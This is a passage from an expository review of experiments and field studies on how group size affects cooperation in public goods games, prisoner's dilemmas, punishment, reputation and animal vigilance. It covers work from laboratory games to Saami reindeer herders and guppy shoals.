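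Boczoń and colleagues found that cooperation rose sharply when groups could exchange messages before playing. In one version of the game, fewer than 1 per cent of players began by cooperating without messages, compared with 95 per cent with them. With messages, cooperation during the game was 80 per cent. This supports the view that uncertainty about others, and not only the temptation to defect, had kept people from cooperating. It also fits Olson's reasons for optimism about small groups, where talking is easier.

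In another version, the group succeeded if two of its four members cooperated. Cooperation was still lower than in pairs that needed both members, although success should have been easier. Boczoń and colleagues attribute this to the new difficulty of settling who will cooperate and who will free ride. Peña and Nöldeke's threshold games suggest a similar effect, because members of a larger group can rely on others to reach a fixed threshold. The lower rate does not necessarily mean that groups failed more often, since a group of four can succeed with two free riders.

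### Motives, learning and selection

Contributions show that people do not simply maximize their own earnings in each round, but several motives lead to the same pattern. Isaac and colleagues proposed that players contribute in order to encourage others. Suppose a player contributes one token and hopes that the others will respond. For the player to earn as much in the next round as if nobody contributed, the others must each give, on average,

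(1 − MPCR)/(MPCR × (*n* − 1)) tokens

The marginal per capita return (MPCR) is the amount each group member receives for every token contributed. At an MPCR of 0.3, a player who contributes one token breaks even if the other members contribute an average of 0.78 tokens each in a group of 4, or 0.02 in a group of 100. At an MPCR of 0.75, the break-even average is only 0.11 in a group of 4. It is 0.83 in a group of 40 with an MPCR of 0.03, where contributions collapsed. Across the experiments, players contributed less where the break-even average was higher.

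If we write the MPCR as *r*/*n*, the expression becomes (*n* − *r*)/(*r*(*n* − 1)), which equals the weight that a public-spirited player must place on the group's payoff. A player who hopes for followers and a player who cares about the group find the same combinations of size and return attractive, so changing *n* and the MPCR cannot distinguish the two motives.

The length of the game can affect how quickly contributions fall. Isaac and colleagues let groups of 10 play for 10, 40 or 60 rounds at an MPCR of 0.3. Contributions fell from 58 to 7 per cent in the 40-round games and from 51 to 19 per cent in the 60-round game. They fell more slowly when more rounds remained. Players who only learned from past rounds would have behaved the same in round 10 of every game, so at least some players were looking ahead. However, only three groups played the longer games, and their members had played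 before.

Concern for later rounds cannot explain contributions in the last round. In groups of 100, 37 to 39 per cent of players gave nothing in round 10, but 15 to 20 per cent gave everything. Those who gave everything could no longer influence anyone, so they presumably cared about the others, wanted to do what was right or misunderstood the game.

Some economists have used the replicator dynamic to model learning within an experiment, with successful choices in place of successful offspring. Isaac and colleagues compared their data with a version by John Miller and James Andreoni, in which contributions always decline and the speed depends on group size and the MPCR only through *r*. The reason is clear in a simple case where players contribute all or nothing and a choice spreads in proportion to its payoff divided by the group's average. A free rider earns one endowment more than a contributor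 in the same group, whatever the group's size. With a larger *r*, everyone earns more, so this gap is smaller relative to the average. If half the group contributes, the share of contributors falls to 38 per cent after one round at a factor of 3, but only to 48 per cent at a factor of 30.

The model correctly predicts similar contributions in groups of 40 at an MPCR of 0.75 and groups of 100 at 0.3, which both have a multiplication factor of 30. But it also predicts the same contributions over time for groups of 4 at 0.75 and groups of 10 at 0.3, which both have a factor of 3, and the smaller groups consistently contributed more. The model also doesn't explain why contributions declined more slowly in longer games.

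Even a model that fitted every round would describe only how people adjust to one another, not how selection shaped their willingness to contribute. Players bring habits and motives from the rest of their lives, and ten rounds for small sums do not change who leaves descendants or who attracts imitators in the wider population. Most experiments also keep groups together, so players can compare themselves only with their own group, where free riders always earn more than contributors. In the evolutionary models, investors can succeed because they also compete with individuals in other groups.

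In the models of unequal groups, an individual invests the same amount in every group it joins. Players in the experiments could adjust their investment to group size, because Isaac and colleagues, Weimann and colleagues, and Martínez-Martínez and Normann all told them how large their group was. In Martínez-Martínez and Normann's experiment, the same students cooperated far more in pairs than in groups of nine. To test whether only the mean group size matters in the linear game, an experimenter would have to let players choose before they learn whether they are in a pair or a group of eight.

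## One-shot and online experiments on the shape of the benefit

In a repeated game, a player may contribute to encourage the others or to keep them from giving up. A single anonymous round removes these motives. Players cannot respond to one another or build a reputation, so whatever they still contribute must come from concern for others, a moral rule, habit or a misunderstanding. Barcelo and Capraro chose one-shot games because in repeated games each round influences the next, which obscures the effect of group size. One-shot games also need fewer participants. Members of a group that plays repeatedly influence one another, so a group of 40 provides little more than one independent observation, while the same group in a one-shot game provides 40.

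A single round also removes some of the ways group size can affect contributions. At an MPCR of 0.75, contributions in the Nottingham groups of two to eight began at about the same level and diverged only in later rounds, so a one-shot version would have found no effect. Players in a one-shot game cannot learn from experience or discover that they misread the rules.

Most of the one-shot experiments took place on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do short tasks for small payments. Participants read that they belonged to a group of, say, 40, made one choice and left. The researchers formed the groups afterwards to calculate the payments. Participants knew the group size only from the instructions and never saw or heard from the other members.

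### Two games with opposite results

Barcelo and Capraro ran two experiments, one with a public goods game and one with the *N*-person prisoner's dilemma. The public goods game was the earlier worked example, with 10 units each and an MPCR of 0.5, played for cents in groups of 4 and 40. In the prisoner's dilemma, each person could keep 10 cents or give them up so that the other members would share 30 cents.

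| | Public goods game, 4 players | Public goods game, 40 players | Prisoner's dilemma, 2 players | Prisoner's dilemma, 11 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to a person who gives everything | 5 cents | 5 cents | 10 cents | 10 cents |
| Gain to each other member | 5 cents | 5 cents | 30 cents | 3 cents |
| Each earns if all give | 20 cents | 200 cents | 30 cents | 30 cents |
| Participants | 62 | 66 | 75 | 78 |
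| Result | gave 39% of their money | gave 69% | 41% cooperated | 26% cooperated |

In the public goods game, the share of people who gave nothing fell from 48 per cent in groups of 4 to 21 per cent in groups of 40, and the share who gave everything rose from 31 to 61 per cent. In the prisoner's dilemma, the larger group cooperated less.

This difference arises because full cooperation is worth more in a larger public goods game, but in the prisoner's dilemma it is worth 30 cents per person at every group size. When the prisoner's dilemma is expressed as a linear public goods game, its MPCR falls from 0.75 in pairs to 0.23 in groups of 11, while *r* rises only from 1.5 to 2.5. Both results therefore fit the distinction between a constant MPCR and a falling one.

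Finding a motive that produces both results is harder. Concern for the group's total payoff explains the public goods game, since the weight a person must give it in order to contribute falls as the group grows. In the prisoner's dilemma the weight needed is one third at any size, because a gift always costs 10 cents and creates 30, so this motive predicts no difference between 2 and 11 players. Barcelo and Capraro showed that a dislike of unequal payoffs predicts less cooperation in larger prisoner's dilemmas but no effect of size in the public goods game.

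They proposed a model in which people imagine how the game would go if everyone acted as a team, allow for the chance that someone deviates, and compare this with everyone acting alone. It predicts the right direction in both games but not the right amounts. In the public goods game, it predicts contributions of 0 and 3.5 cents, but people gave 3.9 and 6.9 cents. In the prisoner's dilemma, it predicts cooperation rates of 50 and 0 per cent, but the actual rates were 41 and 26 per cent.

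The samples were small, which matters most for the prisoner's dilemma. With about 75 people per group size, the true difference in cooperation could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 30 percentage points. The public goods result is stronger, with a plausible range of 15 to 45 points, but the screening questions may have biased it. Participants had to answer four questions correctly before they could play, and Barcelo and Capraro report only how many passed. If people found the 40-player version harder, the test may have removed different kinds of people from the two groups. The questions also asked which choice would most benefit the other participants, which may have prompted people to think about others just before they decided.

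### A larger test with a different answer

In *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes*, Wu, Balliet and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison with 820 people on the same marketplace. Each received 20 tokens and played once in a group of 4, 20 or 40. The larger groups had either the same multiplication factor or the same MPCR as the groups of 4. Participants then estimated how much the others would give.

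| Group size | *r* | MPCR | Participants | Average contribution | Expected from others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 159 | 68% | 57% |
| 20 | 1.6 | 0.08 | 169 | 55% | 48% |
| 40 | 1.6 | 0.04 | 164 | 64% | 54% |
| 20 | 8 | 0.4 | 162 | 70% | 55% |
| 40 | 16 | 0.4 | 166 | 66% | 55% |

With the MPCR held at 0.4, group size made no difference to contributions, although full cooperation was worth ten times as much in groups of 40 as in groups of 4. With *r* held at 1.6, groups of 20 contributed significantly less than groups of 4, but groups of 40 did not.

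Chance alone is unlikely to explain the conflict with Barcelo and Capraro's public goods game. In their data, going from 4 to 40 players raised contributions by at least about 15 percentage points, whereas a rise of more than about 5 points is implausible in Wu and colleagues' data. Contributions in groups of 4 also differed, at 68 per cent in one study and 39 per cent in the other, and people who already give a lot have less room to give more.

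The stakes may account for part of this, because when giving costs almost nothing, a choice in the game is close to a survey answer about how cooperative one is. Each token in Wu and colleagues' game bought a 0.05 per cent chance of winning $2, so all 20 tokens together were worth 2 cents on average, on top of a fixed payment of $1. In groups of 40 with an MPCR of 0.4, giving everything cost a participant 1.2 cents on average. Giving everything cost Barcelo and Capraro's participants 5 cents for certain, and their fixed payment was only 30 cents.

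One-shot choices may also respond less to incentives in general. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* (2024) reports that doubling the MPCR from 0.4 to 0.8 changed average contributions by less than one percentage point, though the data are compatible with a change between a 6-point fall and a 5-point rise. In the repeated games of 1988, by contrast, a higher MPCR raised contributions sharply in groups of 4.

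Wu and colleagues asked why groups of 20 gave less when *r* was fixed. Participants in these groups expected less from the others, had less confidence that the group could reach a good result, and saw more conflict between their own interests and those of the rest. In their statistical analysis, lower expectations accounted for 1.1 tokens of the 2.6-token drop in contributions, confidence in the group for 0.5 and perceived conflict for 0.3. This agrees with the laboratory evidence that uncertainty about others holds back cooperation in larger groups. But participants stated their expectations after deciding how much to give, so some who gave little may have justified it by claiming that others would do the same.

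The recovery in groups of 40 remains unexplained. Wu and colleagues suspected that less cooperative people were more likely to quit the study when they read that they were in a group of 40, but had no data on the people who left.

### Benefits that stop growing

Many real goods have a natural limit, such as the 50 litres of blood that a hospital needs after an attack. If contributions rise with group size while the benefit is growing and fall once it stops growing, groups of intermediate size should cooperate most. Capraro and Barcelo tested this with 1,195 people, about 100 at each of 12 group sizes from 3 to 100.

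Participants chose to join either group A or group B. Each of the first ten people in A added 5 cents to everybody's earnings, and any others in A added nothing. Those who joined B earned 10 cents more than those in A. Joining A was therefore equivalent to contributing 10 cents, with a marginal per capita return (MPCR) of 0.5 for the first ten cooperators and 0 for the rest.

Cooperation rose quickly with group size up to 15 members and then fell slowly. Between 3 and 15 members, each additional member raised the share of cooperators by about 1.9 percentage points, or about 22 points in total. Between 15 and 100 members, each additional member lowered it by about 0.18 points, or 15 in total.

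Capraro and Barcelo had expected the peak at 10 members, where full cooperation just reaches the limit. They suggested that some people cooperate only when they expect few others to, or that the difference between groups of 10 and 15 was a false positive. A simpler explanation is that not everybody cooperates. If two thirds of people cooperate, a group needs 15 members to contain 10 cooperators on average, so contributions remain useful in groups somewhat larger than 10.

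The slow decline afterwards is harder to explain with any theory in which people weigh the consequences of their choice. If a quarter of the members cooperate in a group of 100, the chance that fewer than ten of the other 99 cooperate is below one in a thousand. Another cooperator then almost certainly loses 10 cents without helping anyone. People who worked this out would have stopped cooperating, so those who continued were probably following a general rule or had not thought it through.

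The statistical evidence for the peak is also weaker than one would expect from the number of participants. With 100 people at each size, a measured cooperation rate near one half has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Capraro and Barcelo first fitted a curve with a single bend, and neither of its terms was significant. They then fitted two straight lines that met at 15, the size with the highest cooperation in their data. Joining the lines at the highest point makes a rise before it and a fall after it more likely to appear, even when the peak is partly due to chance.

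They asked no comprehension questions, partly because examples might have influenced people's choices. They argued that confused participants, who choose at random, would only make a real effect look smaller. This holds if confusion is equally common at every group size.

Pereda and colleagues tested the idea again by varying the critical mass, the number of cooperators at which the benefit stops growing. If this limit causes the peak, raising the critical mass from 10 to 20 should move the peak to larger groups. Half of their 200 Spanish volunteers played with each critical mass. Each person made one choice in each of eight sessions, held two weeks apart, as the groups shrank from 40 to 5 members. Participants did not learn others' choices or their own earnings until the end.

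Of the volunteers, 163 took part in the first session and 107 completed every session except one interrupted by a connection problem. Pereda and colleagues list the choices of these 107 people, which give the following cooperation rates for the two critical masses combined.

| Group size | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who cooperated | 25% | 25% | 23% | 27% | 33% | 21% | 32% | 35% |

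Only 73 of the 107 participants took part in the interrupted session, which had groups of 30. In that session, 19 per cent cooperated with a critical mass of 10 and 22 per cent with a critical mass of 20. Cooperation showed no peak at either value and rose slightly with group size. The critical mass made no significant difference. About half of the participants never cooperated, and 8 to 9 per cent always did.

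Pereda and colleagues suggest that the high cooperation in groups of 15 in the earlier experiment may have been an outlier. Without it, cooperation in the earlier data has a broad maximum around 25 members. People who choose repeatedly may also like to be consistent, which would hide a peak, since a peak requires individuals to start cooperating as groups grow and then stop.

Low cooperation offers another explanation. At the rates in the table, a group of 25 contains about eight cooperators and a group of 40 about fourteen. At all but the largest group sizes, most groups would therefore have fallen short of even the lower critical mass. Up to that point, the game is linear, with a constant MPCR of 0.5, and Barcelo and Capraro also found more cooperation in larger groups in that game. Testing what happens beyond the limit would require groups with enough cooperators to reach it.

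Two features of the design make even the slight rise uncertain. Everyone played in the largest groups first and the smallest last, so cooperation may have been higher in larger groups because of their size or because it declined over the four months. Pereda and colleagues checked that the people who dropped out had cooperated about as much as those who stayed, but this does not separate the effect of group size from that of order. They also entered the top-scoring quarter of participants in each half of the experiment into a lottery for €50. In any group, defectors earn more than cooperators, so a prize for scoring higher than others rewards defection.

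### A thousand players

The evidence for groups beyond 100 comes from a repeated game. In *Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games*, Pereda, Tamarit and colleagues (2019) recruited one group of 1,004 volunteers and another of 100. They played online, one round a day for 14 days, without knowing when the game would end. Each player had 10 points per round. The MPCR was 0.1 in the smaller group and 0.01 in the larger, so *r* was 10 in both.

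Average contributions in the two groups were indistinguishable. They started near half of the endowment, rose a little for two or three rounds and then declined slowly. Individual behaviour was also similar across the two groups. About 9 per cent of players in each group gave at least 80 per cent of their points in every round, while 15 per cent in the smaller group and 13 per cent in the larger one never gave more than 20 per cent.

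A player who cares about the group's total payoff would behave this way, because the weight needed to make contributing worthwhile is nearly the same in both groups, at 0.09 in the group of 100 and 0.10 in the group of 1,000. The result does not fit the salience hypothesis, because the distance between the MPCR and 1/*n* is 0.09 in the smaller group and only 0.009 in the larger. In Weimann and colleagues' experiments, a difference of that size more than doubled average contributions. Pereda and colleagues told players what percentage of the pool each would receive, which may have affected the result if players did not compare that percentage with the size of the group.

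People in a large group cannot follow what everyone else does, so they depend on a summary, which in most public goods games is the average contribution. When Pereda and colleagues instead told groups of about 100 how many people had given each amount, most players were giving either everything or nothing by the sixth round. In the two groups given this information, 21 and 15 per cent of players always gave at least 80 per cent of their points, compared with 9 per cent of those who saw only the average.

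The researchers ran the group of 1,000 and the group of 100 that received the same information only once each. Elsewhere in the experiment, two groups of about 100 that received both the average and the full distribution gave noticeably different amounts, and consistently generous players made up 18 per cent of one and 10 per cent of the other. The groups of 100 and 1,000 could therefore have contributed equally partly by luck. A power failure during a public holiday also disconnected the server, which pushed an unusual number of players out of the large group. On average, 12 per cent of recruits in these experiments never appeared, and the total who had left reached 18 per cent by the last day. The contributions of players who left resembled those of players who stayed, except in one group for a few rounds.

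### Punishment and reputation in larger groups

A single anonymous round excludes reputation and punishment. Wu and colleagues added each separately in a second experiment with 1,132 people, in groups of 4, 20 or 40 with *r* fixed at 1.6. Participants either gave all 20 tokens or kept them. One third decided anonymously. Another third knew that some or all group members would see their decision and could then choose partners for a separately paid task. The rest knew that others could pay one token to take three from them.

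Overall, 73 per cent cooperated. Adding reputation multiplied the odds of cooperating, meaning the ratio of cooperators to defectors, by 2.3, and adding punishment multiplied them by 1.7. Reputation worked partly by raising expectations of others' cooperation and confidence in the group, and by reducing perceived conflict. Punishment worked only through expectations of others' cooperation.

Wu and colleagues concluded that punishment and reputation work equally well at every group size, because the differences between sizes were not statistically significant. Punishment multiplied the odds by about 2.8 in groups of 4, 1.4 in groups of 20 and 1.3 in groups of 40. For reputation, the factors were 2.9, 1.8 and 2.4. With about 125 people for each combination of group size and rule, the experiment could easily have missed a real decline in the effect of punishment.

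The experiment also gives less support to the earlier finding that groups of 20 cooperate least. When Wu and colleagues combined the results for all three rules, the cooperation rate was 77 per cent in groups of 4, 69 per cent in groups of 20 and 73 per cent in groups of 40. But among anonymous players, whose situation was closest to the first experiment, the odds of cooperation were only 12 per cent lower in groups of 20 than in groups of 4, a difference well within the range of chance. Most of the gap came from groups with punishment or reputation.

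Participants were also responding to a threat of punishment, since they chose whether to give before any punishment took place. They later decided how they would treat three other members whose choices the researchers had made up. They never had to find the free riders among 39 people or work out who else was punishing them.

In *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of Punishment*, Xu, Cadsby and colleagues (2013) studied that problem in a repeated laboratory game with 560 students in Hangzhou, China. Each group played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and half the groups played the punishment rounds first. As in Wu and colleagues' game, each token spent on punishment took three from the target. Players could see what each member had contributed, but not whom the others punished.

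The table averages over the two orders. A player had 200 tokens to contribute over ten rounds.

| | 4 players, MPCR 0.4 | 40 players, MPCR 0.4 | 40 players, MPCR 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication factor *r* | 1.6 | 16 | 1.6 |
| Contributed without punishment | 35% | 48% | 12% |
| Contributed with punishment | 62% | 76% | 29% |
| Tokens spent on punishment per person | 8 | 30 | 9 |
| Low contributors who received some punishment | 64% | 73% | 41% |
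| Change in earnings per person over ten rounds | −1 token | +699 tokens | −11 tokens |

Punishment raised contributions in every case, but in groups of 40 with the low MPCR, fewer of the low contributors (those in the bottom quarter of their group in a given round) faced any punishment. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of coordination. If each of the other members spends one token on punishment, the single low contributor in a group of 4 receives all three punishments. In a group of 40, thirty people punish ten, an average of three punishments each. But if the punishers choose at random among the ten, about 41 per cent of the low contributors receive fewer than three punishments and 4 per cent receive none.

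At the higher MPCR, players in groups of 40 made up for this by spending more than three times as much. They had more reason to, since each additional token in the pool brought them 0.4 tokens instead of 0.04. At the lower MPCR, they spent about as much as players in groups of 4 and got less for it. In the last round, punishment raised contributions by 11 tokens out of 20 in groups of 4, by 9 in groups of 40 with the higher MPCR, and by only 3 in groups of 40 with the lower MPCR.

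The large gain in earnings comes almost entirely from the multiplication factor. Each token spent on punishment destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target. An extra token in the pool creates a net 15 tokens when *r* is 16, but only 0.6 when *r* is 1.6. Punishment can therefore raise contributions and still leave a group slightly poorer, as it did in both cases with the low factor. The estimates for large groups come from only six groups of 40 at each MPCR, three for each order of play. At the high MPCR, contributions with punishment reached 88 per cent when the rounds without it came first, but only 63 per cent when they came last.

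Whether punishment raises earnings depends on many features of a game besides its size and return. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) varied 14 features at once across 360 versions of the game, with 7,100 participants. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on earnings ranged from a gain of 43 per cent to a loss of 44 per cent. The features also interacted. For example, longer games made punishment more effective, but by how much depended on whether members could communicate.

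## Meta-analyses and field studies

A single experiment can test only a few group sizes and returns, with its own participants, payments and instructions. A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of many experiments, so it covers a wider range of conditions and depends less on the peculiarities of any one laboratory. Researchers can compare average cooperation across studies that differ in some feature, such as group size, but the comparison also reflects any other differences between the studies. They can avoid this problem by averaging the effects from only those experiments that varied the feature themselves, although the result then depends on how each experimenter varied it.

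The effect of group size is harder to pool across studies than most effects, because the return on a contribution usually changes with group size. A database that records only "small group" and "large group" does not distinguish experiments that held the MPCR constant from those that held *r* constant. Most laboratory studies also use groups of about four, so the few with large groups strongly influence any estimate.

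### The laboratory evidence combined

Zelmer (2003), in *Linear Public Goods Experiments*, screened 349 potentially relevant studies and kept 27, which covered 711 groups. The 27 included the 1988 and 1994 experiments on group size. Groups cooperated more with a higher MPCR, when members could communicate, when the same people stayed together, when the experimenter framed the choice positively, and when the players were children. They cooperated less when members had unequal endowments, had played before, or had to state beforehand what they expected of others. Zelmer does not list group size among the significant factors. This is only weak evidence that size has no effect, since hardly any of the 27 studies used large groups.

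Jin, Spadaro and Balliet (2024), in *Institutions and cooperation*, analysed 2,340 average cooperation rates from six decades of research on prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games, covering 229,528 participants. They registered their hypotheses before analysing the data. They included only games with linear payoffs between strangers, so their results do not cover nonlinear benefits or the small groups Olson had in mind, whose members know each other.

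To compare games, they used an index of how well the players' interests agree, known as the K index (it has nothing to do with the mean group size *K*). The index is the gain from everyone cooperating instead of no one, divided by the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs a player can get. In the linear public goods game it works out as

index = (*r* − 1) / (1 + *r* − 2*r*/*n*)

For the four-player example at the beginning, with *r* = 2, the index is 0.5. In a group of 40, it is 0.34 if *r* stays the same and 0.95 if the MPCR stays the same.

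Jin and colleagues estimated how each feature relates to cooperation across studies, holding the other features constant. They then averaged 909 effects from experiments that varied a feature directly. The table gives their main estimates with 95 per cent confidence intervals, taken from the supplement to *Institutions and Cooperation*.

| Feature | Across studies | Within studies | Number of effects within studies |
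|---|---|---|---|
| Less conflict of interests | 0.89 (0.71 to 1.07) | 0.49 (0.35 to 0.63) | 74 |
| Communication | 0.87 (0.59 to 1.15) | 0.46 (0.34 to 0.59) | 191 |
| Sanctions (across studies) or punishment (within) | 0.31 (0.16 to 0.46) | 0.60 (0.49 to 0.71) | 214 |
| Larger group | −0.05 (−0.11 to 0.02) | −0.35 (−0.49 to −0.21) | 103 |

The estimates across studies are changes in the log odds of cooperating. For example, an increase of 0.31 raises cooperation from 40 to 48 per cent. The estimates within studies are in standard deviations. The estimate for conflict across studies is the change over the whole range of the index, and the estimate for communication applies where conflict is greatest. At an index of 0.5, communication adds 0.52, which raises cooperation from 40 to 53 per cent. Sanctions added 0.31 among players who met once and 0.52 among those who met repeatedly.

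The two columns conflict only for group size. Larger groups cooperated about as much as smaller ones in comparisons across studies, but moderately less in comparisons within studies. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the within-study difference means that about 64 per cent of people in the smaller groups cooperated more than the average person in the larger ones. Jin and colleagues describe the support for a group-size effect as inconsistent.

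This is partly because the analysts held the index constant. To keep it at 0.5 while a group grows from 4 to 40, *r* has to rise only from 2 to 2.86, while the MPCR falls from 0.5 to 0.07. The estimate across studies is therefore close to the effect of group size at constant *r*. In another analysis, Jin and colleagues controlled for the MPCR instead of the index, using 1,110 cooperation rates from linear public goods games. The effect of group size then turned positive and just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.053). One would expect this change of sign if people care somewhat about the group's total payoff. The 1988 and 1994 experiments suggest that size should matter more when the MPCR is low. The data showed a difference in that direction, but it was not significant (*p* = 0.41).

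The negative effect within studies combines both kinds of experiment, because Jin and colleagues selected comparisons of larger and smaller groups regardless of what happened to the return. Individual results therefore vary widely. They estimate that the effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere between −1.36 and 0.66. If the effects follow a bell curve, about a quarter of such studies should find more cooperation in larger groups. Researchers who enlarge groups in the usual ways mostly see cooperation fall, but the average does not separate the effect of having more players from the effect of the lower return.

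Group size may also have a nonlinear effect on cooperation. Jin and colleagues ran an exploratory analysis using a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees and can detect nonlinear effects and interactions between features. Group size was among the six most useful predictors, along with conflict of interests, communication, sanctions, the year of the study and the participants' age. However, their main statistical model explained only about 13 per cent of the variation in cooperation between studies.

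### Varying group size and return separately

In the experiment on punishment described above, Alsobay and Rand varied group size and the MPCR independently, along with twelve other features. Groups had 2 to 20 members, and the MPCR ranged from 0.06 to 0.7. The first 320 versions of the game were spread evenly over the possible combinations, in pairs that differed only in whether players could punish. The researchers then drew 20 new pairs at random and ran each version 8 to 12 times.

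In the first set, punishment raised contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of the endowment but lowered groups' earnings from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what groups earn if nobody contributes and 1 is what they earn if everybody contributes everything. In the second set, contributions rose from 74 to 82 per cent and earnings fell from 0.72 to 0.68.

Alsobay and Rand trained a statistical model on the first set to predict earnings with punishment in the second. They then scrambled one feature at a time to measure how much worse the predictions became. Scrambling communication increased the error by 60 per cent, and scrambling whether money started in the private or the common account increased it by 18 per cent. A higher MPCR consistently made punishment more beneficial but hardly improved the predictions. They do not discuss group size, and they say they passed over features that neither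 improved the predictions nor had an effect in a consistent direction.

Group size may still affect cooperation. The model's inputs also included each group's earnings without punishment, which would already reflect any effect of size on willingness to contribute. The groups were also smaller than the groups of 40 in which Xu and colleagues found that punishers failed to coordinate.

### Reindeer herders and forest monitors

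In northern Norway, Saami reindeer herders work in groups called siidas, whose members gather the herds, repair fences and guard the animals together. In 2013, Thomas and colleagues ran two games with 30 licensed herd owners, 42 per cent of those in a district with nine summer siidas of 14 to 76 people. Each herder received vouchers for five litres of petrol, worth about $13, and decided how many to put into a pot for all the participants in the district. The herders then received vouchers for another five litres and made the same choice for a pot within their own siida.

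The median contribution was 3 litres to the siida and nothing to the district. Of the 18 herders who gave nothing to the district, 13 said they had no relationship with it and expected nothing back. The difference therefore reflects familiarity at least as much as group size.

The comparison between siidas is more informative. Each additional member lowered the expected contribution by 0.079 litres (standard error 0.027). The total difference between the smallest and the largest siida is 4.9 litres, almost the whole endowment.

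Such a large effect from only 30 people calls for caution. Three siidas had only one participant each. The effect of the MPCR, which Thomas and colleagues calculated from siida size, was no longer significant when they left out the three participants from the smallest siida. The herders also knew that only licensed owners could share in the pot, and no siida had more than 18 licensed owners. Anyone working out their return would have counted these owners, but the number of owners did not predict contributions. The total number of herders did, although most of them had no part in the game.

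Members of smaller siidas may instead trust one another more or find it easier to monitor one another. But herders in small siidas did not report cooperating more often in their daily work, and people more closely related to their siida did not give significantly more. Thomas and colleagues measured relatedness only among licence owners, so they may have missed some of its effect.

In the Wolong Nature Reserve in China, groups of households each monitor a parcel of forest. Wu Yang, Wei Liu and colleagues (2013) compared groups of different sizes using data going back to 1995. Groups of intermediate size put the most effort into monitoring, and their parcels gained the most forest cover. Yang and colleagues traced this to two opposing effects of group size. In larger groups, each household has more opportunity to leave the work to others, but there are also more people to notice free riding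 and enforce participation.

This peak depends on how well members can hold one another to their duties, which outsiders can influence. The peak that Capraro and Barcelo looked for in one-shot games had a different origin, as the benefit stopped growing beyond a fixed number of cooperators. To improve cooperation within groups, *Collective cooperation*, a summary from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, suggests punishing free riding, strengthening enforcement and letting households with good relationships form their own groups.

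### Shared effort among animals

Researchers can set the size of animal groups and measure both effort and survival. Larvae of the pine sawfly *Neodiprion sertifer* live in dense groups on pine branches. When threatened, they raise their heads and tails, and some release a sticky, resinous fluid from their mouths. The fluid also protects the others, but repeatedly losing it slows a larva's growth. Some larvae never release any and grow faster.

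In *Group Size Dependent Selection for Cooperation Versus Freeloading in Collective Chemical Defence*, Van Meyel, Ritter and colleagues (2026) randomly divided wild groups of larvae into groups of 5 and 20. In half of the new groups, they pressed the larvae with a cotton swab to make them use up their defensive fluid. They placed ten groups of each kind near wood ant trails and counted the survivors after seven hours.

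Larvae in groups of 20 were much less likely to release defensive fluid than those in groups of 5. If 80 per cent of larvae in the small groups released fluid, the estimated effect implies that 28 per cent would in the large ones. The number of defenders would then rise only from four to between five and six, not far from the constant total that theory predicts for a good that everyone enjoys in full.

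Using up the fluid reduced survival much more in groups of 5 than in groups of 20. Small groups therefore lose more when their members stop contributing, and free riders do relatively better in large groups. Larvae in large groups were still safer overall. In a second experiment, Van Meyel and colleagues divided siblings into groups of 3, 10 and 20 and gave them plenty of food. They concluded that larvae in larger groups contribute less because they adjust to group size, not because competition makes the fluid harder to produce.

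Biologists have more often studied vigilance, the time animals spend scanning for predators, which usually falls as groups grow. Michelena and Deneubourg (2011), in *How Group Size Affects Vigilance Dynamics and Time Allocation Patterns*, put rams into groups of 2, 4, 6 and 8 in a fenced meadow and photographed them every second for six hours. Each ram spent less time scanning in larger groups.

In their explanation, rams copy one another and need not weigh costs and benefits. A ram was more likely to raise its head when others had raised theirs, and more likely to go back to grazing when others were grazing. According to the fitted rates, a ram on its own would stop scanning about twice as readily as it would stop grazing, so it would scan about a third of the time. Since most of a ram's neighbours are usually grazing, copying them reduces scanning further, and this effect is stronger in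 larger groups. Without copying, the model predicts that group size makes no difference to scanning. Selection may well have favoured copying because it saves time in large groups, but the decline in scanning alone is not enough to establish this.

When a possible predator appears, a few guppies often leave the shoal to inspect it, which is risky but gives the others information. Padget, Fawcett and Darden (2023), in *Guppies in large groups cooperate more frequently in an experimental test*, kept guppies in groups of 5, 10 or 20 in a shallow pool and revealed a moving model of a predatory fish. Each fish in a group of 20 made six or seven more inspections in seven minutes than fish in the smaller groups. The researchers had expected less inspection in larger groups because they treated it as a volunteer's dilemma.

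The evidence comes from only 15 trials and is weak for the comparison with groups of 5. Guppies in large groups did not spend more total time inspecting the predator, so whether they cooperated more depends on the measure. They did approach it in larger parties, which may have made each approach safer. The guppies also split into shoals of roughly the same size however many were in the pool, so the group sizes they experienced may have differed much less than those the experimenters set up.

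### Groups that nobody assigned

Laboratory researchers decide who plays in a large group, but elsewhere people and animals often end up in groups for reasons that also affect how much they contribute. *Human Activity Dampens the Benefits of Group Size on Vigilance in Khulan* reports 532 observations of wild asses in a Chinese reserve. Vigilance fell with group size, but groups in the zone with more human disturbance were larger (12.4 animals on average, compared with 10.3) and more vigilant (6.7 per cent of the time, compared with 4.8). Comparing only these averages would wrongly suggest that vigilance rises with group size.

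An animal's status can also distort comparisons between lone and grouped animals. During the mating season, male Przewalski's gazelles without a territory often grazed alone. *Effects of Reproductive Status, Social Rank, Sex and Group Size on Vigilance* reports that they scanned 7.0 per cent of the time, compared with 1.6 per cent for males with a territory. They may have been watching for rivals or mates, so their scanning is a poor measure of how much a lone animal needs to guard itself. Over the whole study, scanning fell significantly with group size in females but not in males.

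Larger Saami siidas tend to own more reindeer, which helps them hold good pasture, and a herder with a large herd may care less about a few litres of petrol. In other communities, small groups may consist of close kin, and relatedness can favour investment whatever the group's size. Van Meyel and colleagues avoided this problem by dividing each family of larvae among the different group sizes, which researchers cannot do with villages or herding groups.

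Field studies sample groups that have lasted. Atlas of Science's *A tipping point in the size of human groups for successful cooperation* describes a study of hundreds of communities in the Italian Alps that jointly managed forest and pasture. Between the thirteenth and nineteenth centuries, the region's population more than doubled, but the average community stayed about the same size because communities that grew too large split up. Researchers surveying these communities would find few that were too big to cooperate and might conclude that size does little harm.

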